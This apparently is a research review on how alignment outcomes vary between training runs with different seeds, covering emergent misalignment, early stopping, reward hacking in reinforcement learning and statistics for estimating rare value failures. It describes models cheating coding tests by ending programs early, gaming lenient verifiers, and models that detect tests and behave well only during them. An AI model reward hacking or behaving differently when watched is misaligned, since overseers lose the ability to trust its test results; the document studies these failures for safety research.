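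| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671 billion) | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

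Two equally misaligned runs can easily produce a split result, so the three splits do not by themselves show that the seed determined whether a model became misaligned. Suppose both runs have a true effect of 1 point and the test has a standard error of 0.5. A result then counts as significant if it exceeds about 0.98, which happens slightly more than half the time. The chance that exactly one of the two runs reaches significance is therefore about 50 per cent.

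A fairer test is whether the two effects differ from each other. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9, so the gap of 0.95 between the two effects is smaller than its standard error of about 1.4. The gap is about 1.5 standard errors for Llama-3.1-70B and about 1.8 for Qwen3-30B-Base, if both seeds' effects are equally precise. None of the three gaps reaches the usual significance threshold of about 2 standard errors.

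Schreiber and Goldstein class Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as showing no emergent misalignment, but its two effects have opposite signs and lie about 2.8 standard errors apart. With 11 models to compare, one gap of this size could still be luck. It could also come from chance variation in the secure-code runs.

Of the 11 models with two seeds, the three with split results are the three base models, while all eight post-trained models got the same verdict with both seeds. This may be a coincidence, but it would be worth testing whether misalignment is less repeatable in models without post-training.

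The choice of model mattered more clearly than the seed. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, had a significant effect with both seeds, and this remained true after correction for the 23 tests.

### Stopping before the damage

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved the models at intervals during the 40 steps of training. For each run with a significant effect, they looked for the latest point at which the insecure model was not yet significantly worse than the secure one. By then, the models had learned on average 93 per cent of the insecure coding they would eventually learn. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping at that point would have kept at least 90 per cent of that learning and avoided the misalignment.

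The safe stopping point can depend on the seed. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it was step 8 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed, after 97 per cent of the task, and step 12 with the other, after 75 per cent. A developer who stopped the second Qwen run at step 24 because that was safe in the first would have trained it for twice as long as was safe.

The differences were larger on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Two models became less truthful with both seeds, but at very different stages of learning the task.

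| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Safe until step 20, with 100% of the task learned | Safe until step 3, with 6% learned |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Safe until step 12, with 0% learned | Safe until step 32, with 93% learned |

For each model, early stopping would have worked with only one of its two seeds. The Llama model's first seed had the weaker effect on the general alignment test, where it just missed significance, but early stopping would have failed to preserve its truthfulness.

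These stopping points are inexact because "safe" means only that the test found no significant difference. Noise can move the point, and choosing the latest checkpoint that passes favours late ones that passed by chance. Early stopping can also leave hidden problems. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, and early stopping could not preserve 90 per cent of task performance without misalignment in any of them. Where early stopping does work, the differences between seeds are a reason to test checkpoints from every run instead of reusing the step number from one.

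### Do fine-tunes converge?

There is also good evidence that misaligned fine-tunes resemble one another. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that different fine-tunes converge on the same direction in the model's activations. Changing the activations along this direction changes how misaligned the model's answers are.

The paper also offers a reason why models learn to behave badly more generally instead of only giving bad advice in one field. The general solution achieves a lower loss and survives disturbances to the weights better. The researchers could produce the narrow solution by adding a penalty to the training objective. If training strongly favours one solution, different seeds should usually find it.

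A small preliminary check supports the same conclusion. A researcher fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on bad medical advice, using three seeds for each, and listed the 200 internal features that changed most in each run. (A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to go with a particular idea.) The three Llama runs had 145 of the 200 features in common, and the three Qwen runs had 158. Of ten features linked to misalignment in each model, all ten were on the list for every Llama run, but only five were on the list for every Qwen run.

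These findings are compatible with the warning that the scale of misalignment varies by seed. Two runs can move in the same internal direction and change the same features, but by different amounts, which a list of shared features does not measure.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a different outcome. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate (the size of each training step) rose and fell. Some schedules raised it repeatedly, which might push a run out of one minimum and into another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the one that had learned the advice better, with a lower loss, was also better aligned. The largest alignment gap among these pairs measures how much a better solution might improve alignment.

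This gap reached 17 points on a 100-point scale on the 24 questions from the original research. It was about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful topics. Zhang and colleagues concluded they had found no meaningfully better solution. Runs that learned the financial advice more thoroughly were generally also more misaligned.

Sampling noise cannot explain the 17-point gap, because the models answered each of the 24 questions 100 times, which gives each run's average a standard error of at most about 1 point. The schedules probably produced models that misbehaved on different questions but were about equally misaligned on average over a larger set. Chang and colleagues' study found the same kind of difference between the jailbreak profiles of pretraining runs.

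Models trained under different conditions can misbehave at similar overall rates but in different ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports fairly similar misalignment rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent for models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scored fine-tuned models on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and found that models with nearly identical overall rates could differ substantially in which kinds they showed. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the seed. Scoring models trained with the same recipe but different seeds on those eight behaviours would test whether chance alone can change the kind of misalignment as well as the amount.

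### Reinforcement learning

There is little published evidence on how safety behaviour varies between reinforcement-learning runs. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which tests a safeguard against cheating in a small simulated task, relies mostly on single seeds and describes the lack of averages over several seeds as an important gap. The few studies that repeat their runs mostly concern *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grading to get a high reward without doing the task. AI companies have published little about how a frontier model's values vary when they repeat its reinforcement learning.

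Jose and Stastny (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran, and the instructions hinted at how to do so. They then averaged ten measures of misalignment, such as how often the model framed a colleague for misconduct, into a score between 0 and 1.

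Five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A second recipe first trained the model on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Jose and Stastny had hoped this would stop the cheating from turning into broader misalignment, but the four resulting models scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The two ranges do not overlap, and the p-value of 0.008 is the lowest possible with groups of five and four runs. Comparing any single run of each recipe would have ranked the two correctly, but the measured difference could have been anywhere from 0.01 to 0.30.

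Only the runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned. If chance determines whether a run discovers the cheat, it may also determine whether the model's wider behaviour deteriorates. The synthetic documents helped runs discover the cheat faster and more reliably, so the training recipe can reduce the role of chance.

When a cheat is easy to find, all runs may end up behaving similarly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training a model against a checker that accepted many wrong answers. On average, the checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. Both changes occurred in all five seeds.

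Runs with the same destination can still take different times to reach it. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained a model with four billion parameters on programming problems with a similar loophole, using eight recipes and ten seeds for each. Two of the three authors work at Google Research. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts cheat:

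*onset = the smallest t for which H(t) ≥ 0.5*

Here *H(t)* is the share of attempts at step *t* that cheat. To measure how much the onset varied, the researchers repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset in one group to predict the median in the other. The average error was 23.5 per cent, and it was 44.5 per cent for the recipe that left the problems most prone to hacking until last. The errors were partly due to the uncertainty in both medians, each of which came from only five runs. A simulator that the researchers fitted to ten runs of a smaller model (0.6 billion parameters) had an error of 11.3 per cent.

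Identically trained models can seem to differ in values when they differ only in how soon they learn a behavior. If a developer ends every run at the same step, some models may already cheat most of the time while others rarely do, even if a little more training would have made them all cheat. It is less clear whether timing also explains the differences among Feng and colleagues' runs, which varied widely in how often they admitted failure. Continuing each run for longer would show whether the rates converge or settle at different levels.

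## How can one estimate how often a recipe produces a value failure?

Most of the studies described so far compared averages over a few runs. A developer who will train and release one model also needs to know how likely the next run is to produce a value failure. When that probability is small, it is called the *tail rate*. It is much harder to estimate than an average, because a failure that occurs in one run in 50 will usually not appear in a study of five runs.

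### A test, a threshold and a population of runs

A tail rate depends on a test, a threshold and a population of runs. If *X* is the share of trials in which a run's model behaves badly on the test, and *t* is the threshold, then

*tail rate = probability that X ≥ t in a new run from the population*

The estimate depends on the threshold for counting a run as a failure, as Feng and colleagues' arithmetic runs showed, and on the number of trials per run. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million parameters. Three runs of the released recipe, trained on identical data with different seeds, failed an identity test in 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials. Two of the three runs count as failures at a threshold of 10 per cent, but 50 trials are too few to reliably classify a run near the threshold. A model with a true failure rate of 8 per cent would fail at least 10 per cent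 of the trials in more than a third of such tests.

The population specifies what may vary between runs. Varying only the post-training seed gives the tail rate for one base model, while varying pretraining too gives the tail rate for the whole recipe. These rates can differ greatly. For example, if a bad disposition comes entirely from pretraining and affects one base model in 20, the recipe's tail rate is 5 per cent, but each base model's rate is either 0 or 100 per cent.

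A tail rate also applies only to the exact settings of the recipe. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a network with 11,856 parameters to add two digits and give the last digit of the sum. The network learned the general rule in 20 per cent of runs with no weight decay, 90 per cent with weight decay of 0.1, and none with weight decay of 1.0.

### Failures that every run shares

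Some failures occur in every run of a recipe, while others occur in only some runs. All of McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs failed on one type of unfamiliar sentence, but their accuracy on another type varied widely.

In an invented example, one developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a recipe has a flaw that ruins every run. Another knows that a recipe fails at random in one run out of ten. Both should give their first run a 10 per cent chance of failing. If it passes a test that reliably detects the failure, the first developer can rule out the flaw, but the second developer's next run still has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the first run fails, the first developer has to change the recipe, while the second could train again with the same one.

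You can't tell from a single bad run which kind of failure it is. Chang and colleagues similarly point out that, in pretraining, separating the effect of a run from that of its data recipe takes at least two runs with the same data recipe and post-training.

### What clean runs can establish

If a recipe's tail rate is *p* and its runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

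*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Runs, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the tail rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 20 runs, the bound is close to 3/*n*. Chang and colleagues needed roughly 745 GPU-hours for each pretraining run of a one-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 299 runs would take more than 220,000 GPU-hours.

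The bound of 63 per cent for three runs is high because three clean runs are weak evidence against even a very high tail rate, not because the rate is probably high. A developer may have other reasons to expect a low rate, such as many clean runs of a similar recipe, but the estimate then depends on how similar the recipes are. With no such information, one could treat every tail rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before the first run. The probability that the next run fails after *n* clean ones is then 1/(*n* + 2), or 20 per cent after three.

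Seeing one failure also leaves the rate uncertain. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, one capable agent out of 512 strongly preferred the gem, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.005 to 1.1 per cent, or roughly one in 20,000 to one in 100. This interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the researchers chose the test before looking at the results, but they found the agent by searching for anything unusual.

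These figures assume that the test always detects a bad run. If it detects only half of bad runs, the upper bounds double, so 299 clean runs show only that the tail rate is below about 2 per cent.

### More answers cannot replace more runs

It takes fewer runs to estimate a recipe's average rate of bad behaviour than its tail rate, but even the average requires more than one. Suppose a developer trains *B* base models, gives each of them *P* separate post-training runs, and collects *n* responses from every final model. The variance of the estimated average is

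*σ_b²/B + σ_p²/(BP) + σ_s²/(BPn)*

Here σ_b is the standard deviation between base models, σ_p is the standard deviation between post-training runs of one base model, and σ_s is the standard deviation between single responses. The number of responses appears only in the last term, so collecting more responses reduces only that term. Additional post-training runs reduce the last two terms but not σ_b²/B.

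The table shows a hypothetical case in which σ_b is 3 percentage points, σ_p is 2 and σ_s is 40. A model that misbehaves in 20 per cent of its responses would have this value of σ_s.

| Base models | Post-training runs of each | Responses per model | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 200 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 200 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 1.7 |

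Collecting a hundred times as many responses from one model barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 1,000 responses over ten base models more than halves it. If the developer used only one base model, the standard error could not fall below 3 points. The developer also could not estimate σ_b, so the calculated error bar would leave it out.

Pretraining costs much more than post-training, so the best design often uses several post-training runs of each base model. If one base model costs *c_b* and one post-training run costs *c_p*, the most precise estimate for a given budget has about

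*P = (σ_p/σ_b) × √(c_b/c_p)*

If pretraining costs 100 times as much as post-training, this gives about seven post-training runs per base model with the invented figures. The developer should spend the rest of the budget on more base models.

Published error bars often include only the last term. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the variation between their Greek reasoning runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report. They had been comparing recipes as if training the same one twice would give the same score. Jose and Stastny warn that the error bars in their main results treat each evaluation sample as a separate observation, which can understate the variation between runs. They therefore repeated the analysis with one score per run.

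The formula also assumes that each response comes from a freshly drawn prompt. If every model answers the same few prompts, an unlucky choice of prompts affects all the models alike, and adding runs does not average out that error.

### The multi-bootstrap

Sellam and colleagues developed the *multi-bootstrap* to account for a limited number of runs and a limited number of test items at once. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. For the gender-bias scores of the 25 BERTs, it works like this:

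1. Draw 25 pretraining runs at random from the 25 available, with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 occupations from the 60 in the test in the same way.
3. Calculate the average bias score of the drawn runs on the drawn occupations. Each pretraining run has five classifiers, and their results are averaged first.
4. Repeat the procedure 1,000 times. The spread of the results estimates how much the average would vary with new runs and new occupations.

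To compare two treatments of the same base models, the researchers draw the same runs and occupations for both, which removes differences between base models that affect both treatments equally. With this pairing, the fall in bias after continued pretraining on swapped pronouns had a p-value of 0.001, even though the scores of treated and untreated copies overlapped.

Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 new models on the swapped text from the start. These models had an average bias score of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that saw the swapped text only at the end. Because the two groups came from different pretraining runs, the multi-bootstrap resampled each group's runs separately. The p-value was 0.132, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Resampling only the occupations gave a p-value of 0.053, and resampling only the runs gave 0.005. Someone who relied on the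 last figure, which ignores the limited number of occupations, would have been confident that starting early helps.

The multi-bootstrap works well for averages but badly for tail rates, because resampling adds no information about kinds of run that nobody has seen. If none of the 25 runs fails, no resample can contain a failure, so the estimated interval is zero to zero, even though the upper bound from the table is 11 per cent. If one run fails, a simple bootstrap gives an interval of 0 to 12 per cent, while the exact calculation gives 0.1 to 20 per cent.

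### When outcomes fall into two groups

Another shortcut is to measure a few runs, fit a normal curve to their scores and estimate the failure rate from the curve's tail. This estimate can be badly wrong if the runs form two groups.

In the invented recipe B from the first section, 5 per cent of models give a bad answer 20 per cent of the time and the rest never do. A developer's five runs would usually produce no bad answers, and the fitted curve would then have zero width and predict that failures never happen.

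A normal curve would give the wrong failure rate even if the developer knew the recipe's true average of 1 per cent and its true standard deviation of 4.4 points. The curve predicts that 18 per cent of runs fail at a threshold of 5 per cent, and that 0.07 per cent fail at a threshold of 15 per cent. The true failure rate is 5 per cent in both cases, so the curve overestimates it more than threefold at the lower threshold and underestimates it by a factor of about 75 at the higher one.

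Zhao and colleagues found two such groups in small language models that learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Most of the 80 six-layer runs followed the correct rule on sentences that distinguish the two, but some followed the simpler rule and scored zero. In their Qwen experiment, exam results also split into two groups, but the training loss formed a single smooth group across 80 seeds, so it did not reveal the split.

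It is more informative to estimate each group's share of runs and its typical behaviour separately, as Zhao and colleagues did for models that added long numbers. This requires enough runs to find both groups. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used ten seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia model to study abilities that only some runs acquire. Ten runs are enough to reveal an even split, but about a third of the time they would include none from a group that makes up 10 per cent of runs.

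### Rare behaviour within one model

Researchers have made more progress on the related problem of estimating how often one finished model will do something rare. A test may use a thousand prompts while users send billions, so failures that never appear in testing can appear every day after release.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the *elicitation probability* of a prompt, the probability *p* that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability to a score:

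*score = −log(−log p)*

One method takes the ten highest scores in the test and pairs each with the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of this share falls linearly as the score rises. Extending the line forecasts the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

In a test that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Other forecasts covered how often prompts would exceed a fixed risk level that too few test prompts had reached for the rate to be measured directly. These were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. A normal curve fitted to all the scores was typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more, because it described the ordinary prompts well and the extreme ones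 badly.

The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest, and they assume that users' prompts resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their prompts in response to the model.

*Importance sampling* estimates a rare event by making it common and then correcting for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each harmful one by

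*probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the altered model*

Suppose an altered model gives harmful answers 10 per cent of the time, and each of those answers is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful, and each of these gets a weight of 0.001. Adding the weights and dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. Five hundred samples from the original model itself would probably contain no harmful answers. In practice, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

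Ordinary testing can also hide which model is safer. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave their single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, each complied with 1.6 per cent of them. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 64 per cent.

A third method approaches the rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, test an initial set of prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, and search near them for prompts with responses at least as extreme. Repeating this gives a series of nested events, F₁, F₂ and so on up to Fₘ, whose probabilities multiply:

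*P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)*

If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, four stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the estimates vary greatly depending on which one is chosen. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

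All three methods need some examples of the behaviour, or at least of milder versions of it. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the AI alignment theory organisation ARC, considers cases where nobody can find any. For instance, a model might misbehave only when its input contains a particular cryptographic code, and such an input could be computationally infeasible to find. ARC fitted a probability distribution to a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and used it to estimate the probability of the rare event. In language models with one, two and four layers, this beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better. The target events were single output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

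### From rare answers to rare runs

To apply these methods to the tail rate, one would have to sample training runs instead of prompts or answers. The most obvious obstacle is cost. Jones and colleagues used at least 100 prompts for each forecast, and pretraining a large model 100 times would cost far more than running 100 prompts.

Their method would also need a graded score for every run, such as the share of trials in which the model misbehaves. The worst runs' scores might then show how quickly the tail shrinks. But if bad runs form a separate group, the ten worst of 100 runs could all belong to the good group, and extending a line through their scores would provide no information about the bad group.

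Importance sampling would need an altered recipe that produces bad models more often, and the probability of each resulting model under both recipes. A language model provides the probability of any answer directly, but nobody can calculate the probability that training will end at a particular set of weights. Researchers can calculate the probability of the starting weights, which come from a known distribution, so they could draw them from a different distribution and correct for it exactly. This would help only if bad runs tended to start from a recognizable region, and the experiments that changed one starting weight very slightly suggest that they often do not.

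The same sensitivity is a problem for the staged method, which searches near a bad example for worse ones. Starting weights very close to those of a bad run may be no more likely than any others to produce a bad model.

Branching runs partway through training might work better. A developer could train 100 runs to the halfway point, select the ten that look most worrying and continue each ten times with new randomness. If 20 of the 100 branches failed, the estimate would be 10 per cent × 20 per cent, or 2 per cent, plus the contribution from the 90 runs that did not look worrying. One failed branch would represent a probability of only 0.1 per cent, whereas one failure in 100 ordinary runs represents 1 per cent. However, the method requires an early sign that predicts failure. Branches from one run also share its first half, so they provide less information than independent runs. Feng and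 colleagues found in an experiment with such branches that the second half of training can still matter a great deal.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the probability that weights drawn at random from the starting distribution would form a network that behaves almost exactly like a given trained one. If training produces each kind of network about as often as random drawing would, comparing these probabilities for good and bad networks could help estimate the rate of rare value failures. The evidence for that assumption includes experiments on very simple tasks, where randomly guessing weights until they fitted the training data gave networks that generalized much like ordinarily trained ones. Language models' values are far more complex than those tasks, so the assumption may not hold for them. The method would also need an example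 of a bad network.

### Testing the training process

In the short talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025), who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes testing the program that trains a model as well as the model it produces. The talk has no accompanying paper.

Under the proposal, researchers would build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated people and definition of failure, such as someone using the AI to kill everyone or the AI taking control. They would run the whole training process in each environment, release the resulting model there and see what happens. They could let a simulation continue through a disaster that nobody could allow in reality.

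If the process fails in a share ε of environments, the probability that it passes in all *n* randomly chosen environments is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Passing in 299 environments would give 95 per cent confidence that it fails in less than 1 per cent of environments from the same distribution. This holds however intelligent the models are, provided that the simulations correctly identify failures.

The developer cares about one particular environment, the real world. Kalai acknowledges that the simulations must come from a distribution of which the real world is a plausible member, but even that may not be enough. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the simulated environments have some feature that makes the process fail every time, and the real world has it too. The process would have a 22 per cent chance of passing in all 299 randomly chosen environments. The developer would then correctly conclude that it fails in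 less than 1 per cent of environments, but the real model would still fail.

Repeated runs on the real training data avoid this problem during training, but they don't show what the models will do once they are in use. Kalai's proposal covers more of the ways things could go wrong, but it relies on invented worlds. The other difficulties are practical. Every test includes a full training run, the simulations may be too simple or their failure criteria too strict, and companies would have to agree to use the results. For now, the idea seems most feasible for small models, where researchers could at least learn which kinds of training process fail often.

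### How single runs mislead

Ootani's small network is an example of how easily a single run can produce a false finding. The network sometimes *groks*, meaning it first memorizes its training examples and only later, often suddenly, learns the general rule. Ootani counted a run as successful if the network got at least 70 per cent of new problems right.

Early results suggested that changing the number of processor threads cut the success rate from 95 to 55 per cent. The number of threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds the sums. Ootani then trained the network from 300 seeds with one thread and again with four. It succeeded 74 times with one thread and 81 times with four, a difference that chance could easily produce. But 49 seeds had different outcomes, with 21 succeeding only with one thread and 28 only with four.

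Training on a graphics processor had also seemed to make grokking less likely, with a success rate of 45 per cent compared with 95 per cent on an ordinary processor. Over 100 seeds, however, the network succeeded 85 times on the graphics processor and 86 times on the ordinary one, although 19 seeds succeeded on one processor and failed on the other.

The third false finding was that the network could not learn a harder arithmetic task, which combined two multiplications and an addition. All ten seeds failed when trained on about 8 per cent of all possible problems, but all five seeds trained on 40 per cent succeeded. Ootani attributes this false finding, like the other two, to relying on single seeds. It looks more like a failure shared by every run of one recipe, since more seeds confirmed it and only changing the recipe removed it.

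The first two results are encouraging for measuring a tail rate, because they suggest that a recipe can have a well-defined failure rate even if no individual run is reproducible. Knowing the seed wasn't enough to predict which runs would succeed on different hardware, but the share that succeeded was stable. Measuring the rate precisely still takes many runs. With ten seeds, Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points as noise.

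Single runs remain common in research on larger models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* fine-tuned each of 8 models once on each of 13 harmful datasets, for a total of 104 runs with a single seed. For 12 of the datasets, it also trained a control on harmless answers to the same prompts, using the same seed. The paper argues that differences between the harmful and harmless versions therefore cannot come from randomness in training.

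That argument is too strong. Using the same seed gives both versions the same starting weights for the added parameters, which may remove some of the variation. But the different answers send training in different directions from the first step, and chance differences can then grow separately in each version. The profile of a single combination could therefore look quite different with another seed. Averages over many datasets or models are more trustworthy because much of this variation cancels out.

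*Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for language-model agents, also used a single run, with seed 0, for each result in its main comparison. Additional experiments used two seeds. Two runs can reveal a large difference between seeds but are too few to estimate how often a rare outcome occurs.

### Small models as stand-ins

Hundreds of large runs are too expensive, so the obvious alternative is to measure the variation in small models and assume that larger ones vary similarly. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web text for pretraining, measured seed variance only in its smallest models, which have 400 million parameters, and describes this as common practice. Five seeds were enough there because the worst run on one dataset scored higher than the best run on the other. Measuring seed variance in small models is a reasonable way to check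 a difference in average skill.

Tail rates are riskier to transfer between model sizes, because the shape of the distribution can change. In Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment, models with three layers formed one group that scored around 70 per cent on the distinguishing sentences. Models with six layers mostly scored 100, but some scored zero. A normal curve fitted to the three-layer models' scores would not have predicted this separate group of complete failures. A split can also disappear in larger models, as it did with the Qwen models in the same study.

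Measuring models of several sizes is safer than measuring one size. Zhao and colleagues found that the second group appeared abruptly once models had enough capacity, and that the share of runs in each group then changed gradually. It might be possible to extrapolate this gradual change. But if all the models measured were too small for the second group to appear, the results would not predict it. A disposition that requires advanced abilities, such as recognizing a test, may also not appear in any model small enough to train 300 times.

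Ootani suggests that larger networks might be less sensitive to rounding because they average over more parameters. Small models are more useful for finding which recipes and tests produce varied outcomes than for estimating the risk from a large model.

### Failures that the test does not provoke

A bound on the tail rate applies only to failures that the test can detect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that some attempts to fix emergent misalignment have produced models that pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues. If every run of a recipe had such a hidden failure, 299 runs would all pass the test and give an upper bound of 1 per cent, although the true rate was 100 per cent.

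ARC is particularly concerned about a model that looks for signs of whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. It suggests defining a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might encounter, then estimating how likely the model is to do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. Ordinary sampling would almost never find the relevant inputs, so ARC wants methods that use the model's internal activity. So far it has tested them only on very small models and single tokens.

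A developer needs more runs to find a failure that is easy to provoke but occurs in only a few runs. If every run shares the failure but only unusual inputs reveal it, the developer would learn more by testing one model much more thoroughly. A failure that is both rare among runs and hard to provoke requires more runs and better tests. If one run in 100 has the failure and the test catches it 10 per cent of the time, a developer would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

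## Does it help to train several models and keep the one that passes?

A developer who knows that some runs of a recipe turn out badly can train several models, test them and keep one that passes. Researchers have used this method, called *selection*, for years to get more skilful models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes training reward models, which score a language model's answers so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones. The order of the data and the starting weights of the scoring layer both affected the results, so the researchers tried 3 to 10 seeds and kept the reward model that did best on part of a validation set.

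Selecting for values is harder, because a model with the wrong priorities may still behave well during a test. The benefit of selection depends mainly on how often bad models pass.

### How much a pass should reassure

Suppose 10 per cent of a developer's runs produce an aligned model, meaning one with the values its developers intended. A test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 100 produce aligned models, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 produce misaligned models, and 90 of those also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. In total, 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so the developer needs about 5.6 runs on average to get a model that passes.

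Bayes' rule gives the same result for any test:

*odds of being aligned after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)*

In the example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and aligned models are 9 times as likely to pass, so a pass makes the odds even. If only 1 per cent of runs were aligned, and aligned models were only twice as likely to pass, a pass would raise the chance that a model is aligned to just 2 per cent. Passing three such tests would raise it to about 7.5 per cent if their errors were independent. They might not be, since a model that can recognize one test can probably recognize the others.

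The same rule applies when failures are rare. With a tail rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 of every 100,000 runs produce a value failure. A test that is right 90 per cent of the time passes 100 of these and 89,100 of the 99,000 sound models. The risk that a passing model is bad falls to about 0.11 per cent, and the developer needs only 1.1 runs on average to get one that passes. Most of the rejected models are sound, because the test fails 9,900 sound models and 900 bad ones.

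If bad models pass as often as sound ones, the risk of keeping a bad model stays at 1 per cent however many models the developer rejects. This would happen if the test never provoked the failure, or if bad models detected the test and behaved well only during it. Selection can even increase the risk. For example, if the test marks models down for admitting mistakes, a sound model that reports its errors may fail while a dishonest one passes. If every bad model passes but only half of the sound ones do, about 2 per cent of the passing models are bad.

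The 90 per cent figure is hard to check when bad runs are rare. To measure how often a test catches bad models, a developer needs some bad models, and 100 runs would produce only one on average. The developer could train some models to be bad on purpose, but these might be easier to catch than models that went wrong by chance.

### Testing at the end or training on the test

The developer could change the training objective to penalise failing the test, instead of discarding the models that fail. More models would pass, but a pass might be much weaker evidence that a model is aligned. Training tends to make whatever change lowers the loss most easily. If a misaligned model needs only a small change in its weights to pass, training will probably make that change without changing the model's values. Nearly every model would then pass, but still only 10 per cent would be aligned.

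That is a guess about how training behaves, and it could be wrong. But the 50 per cent figure for selection follows from the assumptions, because the test only sorts models that training would have produced anyway. Similarly, an exam on 20 words from a list of 500 is a good test of who has learned the list, unless the teacher hands out the 20 words beforehand.

In practice, developers often see the scores, adjust the recipe and try again, which gradually fits the recipe to the test. They may also look for the highest score instead of accepting the first model that passes.

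Critics of the argument point out that it considers only how training on a test weakens the test. This training may also produce more aligned models, and the odds that a passing model is aligned depend on both effects. The table compares some invented cases.

| | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among models that pass | Average runs needed |
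|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test used only at the end | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
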